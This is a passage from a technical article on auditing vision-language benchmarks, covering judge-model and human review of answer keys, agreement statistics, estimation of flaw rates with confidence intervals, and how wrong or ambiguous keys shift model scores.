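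The rates also depend on how many questions reached the judge, which saw only those that every model failed. Grounding had just 559 of these, so it could not have lost more than 1.5% of its questions. On MMMU-Pro, they made up 49%. Under ordinary marking, 27 models guessing among ten options would all miss a question only 6% of the time, so a stricter rule, such as rotation or free-text answers, probably produced many of the failures. Stricter marking sends the judge more sound questions, which it can wrongly discard.

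*DatBench* reports no human check of GPT-5.2's verdicts. It cites research that models verify answers better than they produce them, which is some reason to trust the verdicts, but that research doesn't measure how often GPT-5.2 was right about these images. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) treats its own error counts as lower bounds, because a bad question goes undetected if every model agrees with its answer key. The counts in *DatBench* can't be treated as lower bounds, because an unknown number of the discarded questions were sound.

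### Five judges, then people

Yuan and colleagues gave people the final decision. For *MMGist*, they first removed questions that models could answer from text. They then removed those that 12 models answered with more than 90% average accuracy. This left 8,831 of the original 23,250 questions. Each model had answered every question eight times, and a question became a suspect if it met any of five conditions:

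- No model ever matched the key.
- More than half of the answers agreed on something other than the key.
- The most common answer had less than 1.5 times as many votes as the next.
- No answer had half of the votes, or there were at least ten different answers.
- The marking program could read fewer than half of the replies.

These rules flagged 5,477 questions, or 62%. At five minutes each, one person would need about 456 hours to check them all, so five models from different companies (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and ByteDance) reviewed them first. Each model received the picture, question, key and earlier model answers, and chose one of the four labels described earlier. In a second round, each received all five verdicts and could change its own. If at least three models agreed on a problem, human experts reviewed the question. The experts removed 1,569 questions after confirming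 that they were flawed, which is 29% of the suspects and 7% of the original pool.

Because people reviewed every removal, a good question that the judges flagged by mistake took up some of the reviewers' time but wasn't necessarily lost. Flawed questions that the judges passed are harder to notice, because people did not review them. Yuan and colleagues also don't report how many questions the judges flagged, so we can't tell how often the experts overruled the judges. They don't report how many experts took part, what qualified them or how often they agreed.

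The five judges are not fully independent. A judge that sees the other four verdicts may change a correct verdict to match the majority. The judges also saw answers from 12 models, which came from the same five companies as the judges, so a judge may have seen an answer from its own model family. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the judges may share blind spots and that other experts might decide some cases differently.

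### Judges that reject sound questions

In 2024, Gema and colleagues found that Claude 3 Opus was the best of four models at finding faulty MMLU questions, but its F2 score was only about 40 out of 100. F2 is a version of F1 that gives recall more weight than precision. Newer judges seem much better at catching wrong answer keys, but they also reject many sound questions.

The clearest evidence on questions about pictures comes from Qi and Wang (2026), in *When Repair Accuracy Misleads*. They wanted to train a vision-language model on its own mistakes, so they had to remove cases where the answer key, not the model, was wrong. They used pairs of yes/no questions about the same picture, with keys derived from existing labels. Three judge models (Claude Sonnet 5, Seed2.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash) answered each question without seeing the key or the original model's answer. A pair passed only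 if the majority answer matched the key on both questions.

One of the authors also checked 100 pairs that the model had failed, 20 for each of five question types.

| Author's verdict | Pairs | Judges matched both keys | Judges contradicted a key | Judges undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 45 | 30 | 12 | 3 |
| Wrong key | 37 | 1 | 35 | 1 |
| Ambiguous | 18 | 4 | 10 | 4 |

The judges rejected 36 of the 37 pairs with a wrong key, but also 15 of the 45 sound ones. They contradicted the key in 57 pairs, about 1.5 times as many as the author found to be wrong. The judges may do worse on new questions, because Qi and Wang used this sample to calibrate the panel and only one person checked it.

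A rejection is less reliable when wrong keys are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 suspects have a wrong key and 900 are sound. At the rates above, the judges would reject 97 of the questions with wrong keys and 300 of the sound ones, so only 24% of the rejected questions would have a wrong key. A judge that works well on a list of strong suspects can therefore do badly on a whole benchmark, where wrong keys are rarer.

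The judges also disagree with one another. All three gave the same answer to 69% of the questions about whether an object is present, but to only 53% of those about spatial relations. *DatBench* uses a single judge, so it can't detect such disagreements.

### Deferring to the key and missing the detail

Qi and Wang hid the key because a judge that sees it may accept it without checking. The evidence for this comes from a text-only study, *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), in which four judges checked documents for outdated content. When given an incomplete record to help them, they missed faults they had caught from the documents alone. Warning them that the record was incomplete, or presenting it as less authoritative, let three of the four judges catch most of these faults again, but their false alarms also returned. The comparison covered only 24 pairs of documents.

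Judges can also err in the other direction, by trusting their own knowledge over the key. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and told judges to mark replies against them, but the judges often relied on what they knew instead. This is a failure when grading replies, but it helps an auditor looking for wrong keys. Showing a judge the key may therefore make it too trusting on one question and have no effect on another. Neither study used pictures, and GPT-5.2's instructions in *DatBench* discourage it from deferring to the key, so it is hard to predict whether it would trust the key too much or too little.

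A judge may also misread the picture, or read it correctly and still accept a reply that contradicts it. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes both problems. To tell them apart, the researchers asked the judge directly about the picture. If a dispute is over the number on a bus, for example, an auditor can ask the judge for the number without mentioning the key or the models' answers.

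Enlarging the relevant part of the picture also helps. If software shrinks the whole picture before the judge sees it, the judge may wrongly report that the resolution is too low.

An auditor can measure these errors before relying on a judge:

1. Have people confirm 100 sound questions from the same benchmark.
2. Replace the key with a wrong option in 50 of them.
3. Run the judge on all 100 with the key hidden, and compare its answers with the keys.
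4. Run it again with the key shown, and ask whether the key is correct.
5. For each run, count the planted errors it misses and the sound questions it rejects.

If the judge misses many more planted errors when its prompt includes the key than when it doesn't, the key is biasing it toward agreement. Planted errors are probably easier to catch than real ones, because at least one person has usually accepted a real wrong key as correct. The test leaves out ambiguous questions, so the auditor should add some that people have already confirmed are ambiguous.

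### A protocol for people

The expertise a reviewer needs depends on the question. A careful person with the benchmark's definition of "chair" can check whether a photo shows one, but an MMMU question on organic chemistry needs a chemist. In *BenchMarker*, a tool that finds flaws in multiple-choice text questions, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) avoided crowd workers because earlier research had found that they disagreed with experts 25% of the time. *BEAR-Bench* (2026), a test on business and academic documents, used 13 annotators with at least a bachelor's degree in a technical field. Such a degree is enough for reading a chart, but not for every subject in MMMU. Authors often check their own audits, as Qi and Wang did, but it would be better if at least one reviewer had no stake in the result.

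The procedure described earlier hides the key until reviewers have written down their own answers. It should also hide the models' answers and any judge's verdict until then. Reviewers shouldn't know which questions are suspects, because people who expect a flaw tend to find one. To prevent this, the auditor can mix in randomly chosen questions, as Mohammad and Younis did for their AI auditor, and present everything in random order. For *MoGround* (2026), a dataset that tests whether irrelevant pictures or text distract models, two authors judged the same 250 items in a fixed order without seeing any model's answers. They could not skip difficult items.

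After recording a first verdict, the reviewer should see the answer key and the models' reasons, because a model may have noticed a small sign that the reviewer missed. The auditor should keep both the first and final verdicts, because many changes mean that either the reviewers were careless at first or the models are persuading them.

Reviewing random questions also shows how strict the reviewers are. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) found that 81% of flagged text questions were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of unflagged ones. *BEAR-Bench* reports that a manual audit confirmed 99% of its flagged items as wrong or ambiguous. Without a figure for unflagged items, it is hard to know how much of this is due to good flagging and how much to strict reviewers.

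Two people should check each suspect question independently. If each gives the wrong verdict on 10% of the questions and their errors are unrelated, they will disagree on 18% and both be wrong on 1%. Real errors are seldom unrelated, because a blurred picture or a common misconception affects both people, so both will usually be wrong on more than 1%.

If two full reviews are too expensive, one person can check everything and another a random sample. Balepur and colleagues had a second annotator label 50 questions for each kind of flaw, and the two annotators agreed more than 80% of the time. A person working alone can at least check some questions twice. Qi and Wang did this for a separate set of test questions and dropped those whose repeated answers differed. Checking twice catches lapses of attention, but not mistakes that come from misunderstanding a category.

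*How to settle disputes.* Each reviewer should first write a sentence on what they saw or which source they used. Many disputes end there, because one reviewer noticed a detail the other missed. If they still disagree, a third person who knows the subject better should decide. A simple majority isn't always the best rule, since two people who don't know the subject can outvote one who does. Li and colleagues' rules for their five-person panel partly allow for this. The original verdicts should be kept and, if possible, published. The *MoGround* team released both annotators' labels and the random seed used to draw the sample, so others can repeat the check.

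*"Cannot tell" answers.* Reviewers need a "cannot tell" option, or they will guess. But this answer can mean that the picture doesn't show the answer or that the reviewer doesn't know the subject, and the form should ask which. If two qualified people can't find the answer in the full-size picture, that supports classifying the question as having no right answer. If a reviewer lacks the knowledge, the question needs a different reviewer. Qi and Wang let their judges answer "uncertain" for missing evidence, ambiguity or any other doubt, so a count of those answers can't separate the causes. They also dropped pairs from their test set when the human annotator answered "can't tell". This is fine for building a test, but dropping such questions from an audit would make the benchmark look less flawed than it is.

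A suspect counts as a confirmed flaw once two qualified reviewers, or the person who settles their dispute, can name the state of the key and point to the evidence. All other suspects stay unsettled, and the audit should report how many there are. If time runs out, the auditor can report precision at *k*, a measure Truong and colleagues use. It is the share of the *k* most suspicious questions that are confirmed flaws.

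### Cohen's kappa for two annotators

Two annotators who call most questions sound will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of questions on which they agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each handed out the same number of labels at random.

Suppose annotators A and B check 100 questions.

| | B: flawed | B: sound | Total |
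|---|---|---|---|
| **A: flawed** | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| **A: sound** | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| **Total** | 25 | 75 | 100 |

1. They agree on 15 + 70 = 85 questions, so *p*ₒ is 0.85.
2. By chance, both would say "flawed" on 0.20 × 0.25 = 5% of the questions and "sound" on 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%, so *p*ₑ is 0.65.
3. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.57.

The annotators achieved a little over half of the agreement that was possible beyond chance.

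Now suppose that flaws are rarer. Each annotator flags five questions, with only one in common. They agree on 92 of the 100 questions, more than before, but *p*ₑ rises to 0.905, so kappa falls to 0.16. The annotators agree that most questions are sound but hardly agree on which ones are flawed.

This happened in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues, 2026), an audit of HellaSwag, a text benchmark in which models choose the most sensible ending to a description. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had the answer key. Its verdict on whether the keyed ending was illogical matched those of two people on 92% and 91% of 100 questions, but its F1 scores for finding the endings they had marked as illogical were only 0.33 and 0. The two people agreed with each other on 88% of the questions, but a measure similar to kappa was −0.05, slightly worse than chance. The sample had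 too few flaws to show whether the judge is reliable, and the people's labels weren't a dependable standard either.

Balepur and colleagues guard against this by comparing judges with a trivial rule that labels every question as sound. On exam questions written for students, the rule was right about writing errors 93% of the time, with a kappa of 0. GPT-5 was right 87% of the time, with a kappa of 0.30, so an auditor who looked only at accuracy would have chosen the rule over GPT-5.

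Kappa can also measure agreement between a judge and a person. If we count Qi and Wang's wrong and ambiguous pairs as flawed, and every pair that the judges did not pass as rejected, the panel and the author agree on 80 of 100 pairs, and kappa is 0.59. That is close to the value for A and B, but the panel rejected 15 sound pairs and passed only five flawed ones. Kappa does not show this imbalance, so an audit should publish the full table of verdicts with it. A high kappa also does not show that the verdicts are right, because two annotators can make the same mistake, such as taking a scooter for a motorcycle.

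## Estimating how much of a benchmark is flawed

The flaw rate is the share of a benchmark's questions that are flawed. For POPE, published figures that could be read as a flaw rate range from 5.5% to 55.7%. They differ mainly because researchers counted different faults and divided by different totals.

### Rates among hard questions

The highest figure comes from the 19-benchmark audit by Li and colleagues (2025), which had five steps:

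1. They drew up to 1,000 random questions from each benchmark, 17,912 in total.
2. Three models (GPT-4o, InternVL-2.5 and QwenVL-2.5) each chose a best option and a possible alternative. A model got credit only if its answers with five different random seeds all matched the key.
3. A question counted as hard if the models' combined answer was wrong, or if all three wavered between the same two options.
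4. Five PhD candidates checked the hard questions independently, in shuffled order.
5. The number of flawed questions, divided by the number of hard ones, gave a score called "fallacy".

On POPE, 11.9% of the questions were hard, and the panel found a wrong key in 55.7% of those. To get the share of all questions, multiply the two:

flawed share of all questions = flawed share of hard questions × hard share of all questions.

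For POPE, this is 0.557 × 0.119 = 6.6%, or about 66 questions in 1,000. The same conversion works for the other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Hard questions | Flawed, of the hard questions | Flawed, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 11.9% | 55.7% | 6.6% |
| A-OKVQA | 15.7% | 59.7% | 9.4% |
| MMBench 1.1 | 17.2% | 30.6% | 5.3% |
| SEED-Bench-2-Plus | 39.7% | 64.6% | 25.6% |
| HallusionBench | 46.5% | 26.9% | 12.5% |
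| MMStar | 54.6% | 13.5% | 7.4% |
| MME-RealWorld | 66.6% | 48.0% | 32.0% |

POPE and MMStar have almost the same overall share of flawed questions, although their fallacy scores differ by a factor of four. POPE is so easy for the three models that most of their apparent failures come from wrong answer keys. MMStar has many more hard questions without flaws, so flawed questions make up a small part of its hard set.

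The fallacy score therefore depends on the models as well as the benchmark. Stronger models would fail fewer sound questions but would still lose the point when the answer key is wrong, so a benchmark's fallacy score could rise over the years even if its questions stayed the same.

The converted rates are slightly too high for some benchmarks because a few questions count as hard twice, once for a wrong answer and once for inconsistent answers. These questions make up 2.5% of the MMStar sample and 2.9% of the MME-RealWorld sample. Correcting for the double counting lowers the rates to about 7.0% for MMStar and 30.6% for MME-RealWorld.

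### Why the converted rates are lower bounds

The converted rates include only flaws in hard questions. If the models' answers match the key of a flawed question, the question looks easy and nobody checks it. On POPE, 881 of every 1,000 questions go unchecked. If 5% of those 881 were flawed, the benchmark's flaw rate would rise from 6.6% to 11%.

The panel's rules for merging verdicts also favour keeping the answer key, since two of five votes can be enough. But the panel could also have faulted sound questions, because its members came from computer science, sociology, psychology and AI for science, and some of the specialist questions may have been outside their fields. The rates are lower bounds only if this seldom happened.

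### Do harder benchmarks have more flaws?

Across the 19 benchmarks, those with a larger share of hard questions tended to have a lower fallacy score, which is the share of a benchmark's hard questions that are flawed (the correlation is −0.41). MMStar is the second hardest benchmark and has the lowest fallacy score. Li and colleagues nevertheless write that excessively difficult questions often lead to flaws. They point out that nearly all the fallacy scores are above 20%, and that MME-RealWorld, the hardest benchmark, has a score close to 50%.

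The converted rates fit the claim better, since their correlation with the hard share is 0.63. This is partly because the panel could find flaws only among hard questions, so a benchmark's converted rate could not exceed its hard share, which is 11.9% for POPE and 66.6% for MME-RealWorld.

Flaws also make a benchmark look harder. When the key is wrong, three models that answer correctly are all marked wrong, so the question counts as hard. Subtracting the flawed questions lowers MME-RealWorld's hard share from 66.6% to 34.6%, below MMStar's 47.2%. Doing the same for every benchmark lowers the correlation between hard share and the converted rate from 0.63 to 0.21, which is too weak to mean much with 19 benchmarks. This probably subtracts slightly too much, because some flawed questions would be hard even with a correct key.

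Leaving out MME-RealWorld also lowers the original correlation from 0.63 to 0.38. Questions about tiny objects may still plausibly produce more labelling errors, but these data are weak evidence that hard questions in general do. A better test would have people check random samples of both easy and hard questions.

### Several rates for the same benchmark

The table compares rates for three benchmarks, all as shares of the questions in the last column.

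| Benchmark | Source | What was counted | Rate | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | Li and colleagues | wrong keys among hard questions | 6.6% | 1,000 sampled questions |
| POPE | Neuhaus and Hein | wrong keys; ambiguous questions | 5.5%; 9.1% | all 9,000 questions |
| POPE | Mohammad and Younis | labels an AI auditor judged wrong, with an estimate for unchecked questions | 8.5% | all 9,000 questions |
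| MMStar | Li and colleagues | all three flawed states among hard questions | 7.4% | up to 1,000 sampled questions |
| MMStar | Degtiarev and colleagues | unchecked suspects | 8.9% | all 1,500 questions |
| MME-RealWorld | Li and colleagues | all three flawed states among hard questions | 32.0% | 1,000 sampled questions |
| MME-RealWorld | *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations* | questions that 27 models failed and a judge model discarded | 20.9% | 19,871 questions in four parts |

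**POPE.** The panel's 6.6% could still be a lower bound, even though a full relabelling found only 5.5% wrong keys. The relabelling put ambiguous questions, such as those about teddy bears, in a separate category. The panel recorded no POPE question as having several right answers, so it may have counted some ambiguous ones as wrong keys. The difference is also small enough that it could be due to chance in which 1,000 questions were chosen.

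The total of 9,000 includes 1,500 questions three times, because POPE's three sets share the same questions with the key "yes". Because those questions have more errors than the ones with the key "no", counting each of them once lowers the relabelling rates to about 3.6% wrong and 6.7% ambiguous, assuming that the "no" questions do not repeat. Counting the repeats is appropriate for describing published scores, and counting each question once is appropriate for describing the work needed to correct the benchmark.

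**MMStar.** The two rates are close, but they measure different things. Degtiarev and colleagues note that their 8.9% is of the same order as earlier annotation-error rates, but nobody has checked the questions they flagged, and a less strict rule for disagreement with the key flags 23.9%. Wrong keys alone make up 4.3% of the panel's MMStar sample, so the two studies agree less than their overall rates suggest.

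On MME-RealWorld, the panel checked the 67% of its sample that was hard, while the judge model in the other study checked only the 26% of questions that all 27 models failed. This may explain why the panel's overall rate of flawed questions is higher, even though it rejected 48% of the questions it checked and the judge discarded 80%. Their diagnoses also differ. The panel attributed only about a tenth of the flawed questions to several right answers, while the judge marked 84% of its discards as ambiguous.

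The overall discard rate also depends on the mix of questions. The judge discarded 5% of the questions about diagrams and tables and 50% of those about video monitoring. Weighting the four parts equally would raise the overall rate from 20.9% to 26%. *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations* also leaves out about a third of MME-RealWorld's 29,429 questions.

Flaw rates can also differ between versions of a benchmark. The panel's converted rate is 9.1% for MMBench 1.0 and 5.3% for version 1.1. *Annotation-Efficient Vision-Language Model Adaptation to the Polish Language Using the LLaVA Framework* (2026) reports that 3.56% of MMBench's 1,292 unique questions are flawed. It lists another 3.02% that depend on a foreign language or culture, but doesn't count them as flawed. Counting them would nearly double the rate, to 6.58%.

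One study can produce several rates. The 1,569 questions that Yuan and colleagues removed after human review are 29% of the questions they suspected were flawed, 18% of the questions that reached that stage, and 7% of the original pool. None of these is the flaw rate of the original pool, because earlier filters had removed 14,419 questions without anyone checking them for flaws.

### Sampling the questions that nobody suspects

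A sound estimate requires checking both the questions that the signals flag as suspect and a random sample of the rest. If the signals flag 100 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions, that means checking those 100 and a random sample of the other 900.

1. Check all 100 suspects. People confirm that 60 are flawed.
2. Draw 150 of the 900 unflagged questions at random and check them in the same way. People find 6 flaws, or 4%.
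3. Apply this rate to all the unflagged questions: 900 × 4% = 36.
4. Add the two groups: 60 + 36 = 96 flawed questions, or 9.6%.

Counting only the 60 confirmed suspects gives 6%, which is too low because it treats the other 900 questions as sound. Pooling all the questions that people checked gives 66 flaws in 250, or 26.4%, which is far too high because suspects make up 40% of the checked questions but only 10% of the benchmark.

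*MOSAIC* (2026), a benchmark of long-term memory in conversational systems, avoids the second mistake by weighting its audit results. Its first audit covered 100 questions, 70 of which had failed an earlier check, and annotators judged 69% of the answer keys correct. But only 119 of the 864 candidate questions had failed that check. Weighting the passed and failed questions by their shares of the candidates raises the estimate to about 92%. The released version dropped most of the doubtful questions, and the estimate for its answerable questions is 97.8%.

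### A range for the estimate

Another random sample of 150 might contain three flaws or ten, so the estimate needs a range. The Wilson interval gives a range of true rates that are compatible with the sample. With *x* flaws among *n* questions and *p* = *x*/*n*, its limits are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for the usual 95% interval. For 6 flaws in 150 questions:

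1. *p* is 0.04 and *z*²/*n* is 3.84/150 = 0.0256.
2. The centre of the interval is (0.04 + 0.0128) / 1.0256 = 0.0515.
3. The square root is 0.0173, so the distance from the centre to each limit is 1.96 × 0.0173 / 1.0256 = 0.0330.
4. The flaw rate among the unflagged questions is therefore between 1.8% and 8.5%, or about 17 to 76 questions out of 900.
5. Adding the 60 confirmed suspects gives 77 to 136 flawed questions, or 7.7% to 13.6% of the benchmark.

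The flagged questions don't widen the range because people checked all of them. The range is slightly wider than necessary because the formula doesn't account for the sample covering a sixth of the unflagged questions.

A simpler formula, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), works badly when flaws are rare. If the 150 questions contained no flaws, it would give a range of 0% to 0%. The Wilson interval would still extend to 2.5%, or about 22 flawed questions among the 900. *TraceAV-Bench* (2026), a benchmark about long videos, similarly notes that even if its audit of 330 of its 2,200 questions had found no errors, up to 18 could remain in the benchmark at 95% confidence. The audit found 13 affected questions, or 3.9%. The team replaced four of them but left the replacements out of the published rate, which they would have lowered.

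A confidence interval describes only the quantity that the researchers counted. Degtiarev and colleagues give a Wilson interval of 7.6% to 10.5% for the share of suspect questions in MMStar, treating its 1,500 questions as a sample from a larger supply of similar ones. This isn't a range for MMStar's flaw rate, because it doesn't account for suspects that turn out to be sound or for flaws that the signal missed.

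### How many questions to check

The example required 250 checks. A plain random sample of 250 questions from the benchmark would have contained about 24 flawed ones, giving a range of 6.5% to 13.9% for the share of the benchmark that is flawed. The two-part method gives a somewhat narrower range and identifies 66 flawed questions to repair. Doubling the unflagged sample to 300 would narrow the range to 8.1%–12.2% if 4% of the sample were again flawed.

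A plain random sample is enough when flaws are common. *SALUS* (2026) tests ways to find errors in BIRD, a benchmark in which models turn questions into database queries. Reviewers checked a random sample of 200 of BIRD's 1,534 development tasks and found errors in 68, or 34%. The Wilson interval is 28% to 41%, which is narrow enough to conclude that BIRD has a serious problem. The team also compared the sample with the full set to make sure that both had similar proportions of each difficulty level and database.

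The same sample can also provide estimates of a detector's precision, *P*, and recall, *R*. If the detector flags *F* questions, the benchmark has about *F* × *P* / *R* flawed questions. In the worked example, precision is 60% and recall is 60/96, or 62.5%, so the result is again 96.

If flaw rates vary a lot between parts of a benchmark, as they seem to in MME-RealWorld, sampling each part separately and weighting the results by the size of each part gives a better estimate. Some benchmarks, such as POPE, ask several questions about each picture, and 150 questions about 25 photos provide less information than 150 questions about 150 photos. The Wilson interval assumes that the questions are independent, so it would be too narrow for the 25-photo sample.

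Mohammad and Younis used the two-part method on POPE. The 296 wrong labels among their suspects and the roughly 470 expected among the other questions add up to the 8.5% in the table. There were only 5 errors among the 92 controls, so the Wilson interval for the total is wide, from 5.5% to 14.9%. It includes the relabelling's rates both for wrong keys alone (5.5%) and for wrong and ambiguous questions together (14.6%). Some of the controls came from other sets of questions, so the estimate assumes that POPE's unflagged questions have a similar error rate.

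### What annotator error does to the result

In the worked example, each flaw found in the random sample stands for six questions, because 150 questions represent 900. If the annotator wrongly marked one of those questions as flawed, correcting the mistake lowers the estimate from 9.6% to 9.0%. Correcting the same mistake about a suspect changes it by only 0.1 points. In the POPE audit, each control stands for about 94 questions, so changing the verdict on one control moves the estimate by about one percentage point.

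If the annotators' error rates are known, a standard formula corrects for them. Let *q* be the share of questions they fault, *s* the share of flawed questions they catch, and *e* the share of sound questions they wrongly fault. The true share of flawed questions is then

(*q* − *e*) / (*s* − *e*).

Mohammad and Younis apply this correction to an imperfect detector elsewhere in their work. Here it is applied to the worked example, separately for the suspects and the unflagged questions.

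| Annotators' errors | Flawed suspects | Flawed unflagged questions | Flaw rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 36 | 9.6% |
| Miss 10% of flaws | 67 | 40 | 10.7% |
| Wrongly fault 2% of sound questions | 59 | 18 | 7.8% |
| Both | 66 | 20 | 8.6% |

If annotators wrongly fault 2% of sound questions, those mistakes account for about half of the apparent flaws in the unflagged group. At 4%, they could account for all of them. The planted-error test described earlier for judge models can also estimate both error rates for human annotators. A second annotator should also recheck every flaw found in the random sample, since these questions, only six here, affect the result more than any others. Rechecking some of the questions that passed helps to estimate how many flaws the annotators miss.

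Unsettled questions can also change the rate. With three more unsettled questions in the random sample, the flaw rate would be 9.6% if all three were sound and 11.4% if all were flawed. The auditor should publish both figures, each with its own interval.

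## How each kind of defect moves a model's score

How far a model's score is off depends on both the share of flawed questions and how the model answers them. The effect is easiest to calculate for questions with wrong answer keys.

### Wrong keys

Suppose a share *e* of a benchmark's questions have a wrong key and the rest are sound. A model answers a share *a* of the sound questions correctly. On the others, it gives the wrong answer listed in the key with probability *g*. Its observed score is

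(1 − *e*)*a* + *eg*.

A perfect model has an *a* of 100% and a *g* of 0, so it scores 1 − *e*, or 92% if 8% of the keys are wrong.

Wrong keys also shrink the gap between models. If two models have the same *g*, a true gap of 5 points becomes 4.6 points when *e* is 8%. The gap usually shrinks further, because a weaker model makes more mistakes and some of them match the wrong key. If each model is equally accurate on questions with correct and wrong keys, and its mistakes are spread evenly over the other options, then *g* is (1 − *a*)/(*k* − 1) for questions with *k* options. The observed gap is then the true gap multiplied by 1 − *ek*/(*k* − 1). When *e* is 8%, this factor is 0.84 for yes/no questions, 0.89 for four options and 0.91 for ten.

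The models stay in the right order under these assumptions, but the order can reverse if the weaker model makes the same mistakes as the people who wrote the answer key. Here is an example with an *e* of 8%.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on sound questions (*a*) | 95% | 94% |
| Chance of matching a wrong key (*g*) | 5% | 20% |
| Points from sound questions | 87.4 | 86.5 |
| Points from wrong keys | 0.4 | 1.6 |
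| **Observed score** | **87.8%** | **88.1%** |

Model B leads although it is weaker. In general, the order reverses if *e* times the difference in *g* exceeds (1 − *e*) times the difference in *a*. For a true gap of one point, the weaker model's *g* must be more than 11.5 points higher if 8% of the keys are wrong, and more than 49 points higher if 2% are. Reversals between close models are therefore plausible on a benchmark with many wrong keys and unlikely on one with few.

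A *g* of 20% is well above the 2% that evenly spread mistakes would give Model B on four-option questions, but image classifiers can exceed 20%. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) studied the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. When people later relabelled the photographs, they found that 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. One classifier, ResNet-50, disagreed with the original label on a quarter of the photographs, and 28% of those had a wrong label. That is about 7% of all the photographs, which leaves about 4% where ResNet-50 matched a wrong label. Its *g* was therefore about 37%, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. ResNet-50 had learned from ImageNet's training labels, which probably contain similar mistakes, so a vision-language model without that training may match fewer wrong labels.

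When a model's answers match wrong labels, its score can also hide how many labels are wrong. Guo rescored models on part of ImageNet-Hard, a set of photographs that an earlier model could not classify. Although 32% of these photographs had no correct label among the accepted answers, correcting the labels changed the best model's accuracy by only 1.0 point. Corrections restore points the model unfairly lost and remove points it unfairly won, so a small net change doesn't mean there were few errors.

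### Memorised keys and scores above the ceiling

If a model memorises a benchmark's answer keys during training, both *a* and *g* rise. If 8% of the keys are wrong, a model with an *a* of 94% and a *g* of 5% scores 86.9%. If it then memorises half of the keys, *a* rises to 97%, *g* to 52.5% and the score to 93.4%. More than half of this gain comes from the 8% of questions with wrong keys.

The new score is higher than the 92% that a perfect model would get. A score above 1 − *e* is therefore a warning sign that the model is reproducing errors in the key. If *s* is the score, *g* must be at least

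(*s* − (1 − *e*)) / *e*,

which is 18% in this example. The true figure is higher because the model also misses some sound questions.

The ceiling is only as reliable as the estimate of *e*. *TamilEOT* (2026), a speech dataset, estimates that 97.1% of its test labels are correct and warns that accuracy much above this would mean agreeing with labeller error. It does not treat 97.1% as a hard limit, because the estimate comes from 197 clips that one person listened to. An auditor should compare a model's score with the full range of plausible ceilings. If between 5% and 10% of the keys are wrong, the ceiling is between 90% and 95%, so a score of 93% is not yet suspicious.

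The same reasoning can also check an audit. The judge model for DatBench discarded 420 of MMMU-Pro's questions, but the best models now miss only about 190. Even if all 190 misses were among the discarded questions, these models would still match the key on 230 of the 420, or 55%. Guessing among ten options can't explain a rate that high. Probably the judge discarded many questions with a usable key, the models memorised some keys, or both.

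A confirmed list of wrong answer keys allows a more direct test for memorisation. If a model matches far more of these keys than its mistakes on sound questions would predict, it may have memorised them, or it may just make the same mistakes as the labellers.

Benchmarks reuse one another's questions, so a model that memorised a wrong answer from the key can gain a point for each copy of the question. Land found that later benchmarks repeat faulty answers from older ones such as GSM8K, sometimes in many generated variants.

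### Several right answers

If two options are right and the key lists only one, a model that understands the question has about a 50% chance of being marked correct. A random guesser has a 25% chance with four options, so the question still separates good models from bad ones, but less well. On a yes/no question with two defensible answers, the model and the guesser both have a 50% chance, so the question can't separate them.

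These coin tosses add noise to the scores. Suppose 60 of 1,000 questions have two right answers. Two equally good models that choose independently will each get about 30 of those 60 points, but their scores will typically differ by about half a percentage point. Rerunning the test may not remove this noise, because a model tends to pick the same answer each time.

Labellers may also make this choice the same way each time. If they counted teddy bears as bears, a model that does the same is marked right on all those questions, while a model with a stricter definition is marked wrong. The score then partly measures whether the model shares the labellers' definitions.

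The full relabelling of POPE found wrong keys on 5.5% of questions and ambiguity in another 9.1%, leaving 85.4% with neither defect. A perfect model that matched the key on half of the ambiguous questions would score 85.4% + 4.55%, or about 90%. InternVL2.5-26B's precision and recall, given earlier, also correspond to an accuracy of about 90%, so its score on the original keys alone can't distinguish it from a perfect model.

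### No right answer

If none of the options is right, a model gets the point only by choosing the option the key wrongly lists as correct. With four options, a random guess does so 25% of the time. A model that correctly says that no option fits gets no point, because the marking program finds no matching letter.

The scoring therefore favours a model that always picks an option. If 4% of a four-option benchmark's questions have no right answer, a model that guesses on all of them scores one point more than an equally capable model that responds to each by pointing out the flaw. That is more than the 0.76-point gap between the two leading models on Vals AI's version of MMMU-Pro.

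### Unclear pictures, missing context and mismatches

An unclear picture favours models that guess the typical answer. Suppose a photograph is too dark to show the colour of a fire engine, but the labeller knew it was red and wrote that in the answer key. A model that assumes fire engines are red will score higher on this question than one that says the colour isn't visible. That assumption would fail for a yellow fire engine, but across many such questions the typical answer will usually be right more often than a random one.

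Missing context can also reward assumptions and guesswork. A question based on US law that doesn't name the jurisdiction favours models that default to US law. If a question refers to a missing table, a model may still get the answer right by choosing the option that looks most like a textbook result.

When a question has the wrong picture, the answer key usually matches the intended one. A model that relies on the wrong picture will probably answer incorrectly, while a model that ignores it can still answer correctly from the text. Testing a model without the pictures on confirmed mismatches gives a rough estimate of how many points a model can get by ignoring them.

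The next example adds these flaws to the earlier comparison. Model A objects when it can't find an answer, and Model B always picks one. The last two rows assume that Model B's guesses are marked correct 25% of the time when no option is right, and 60% of the time when the picture is unclear or mismatched.

| Kind of question | Number | Model A's points | Model B's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 900 | 855 | 846 |
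| Wrong key | 40 | 2 | 8 |
| Two right answers | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| No right answer | 20 | 0 | 5 |
| Unclear or mismatched picture | 20 | 0 | 12 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **867** | **881** |

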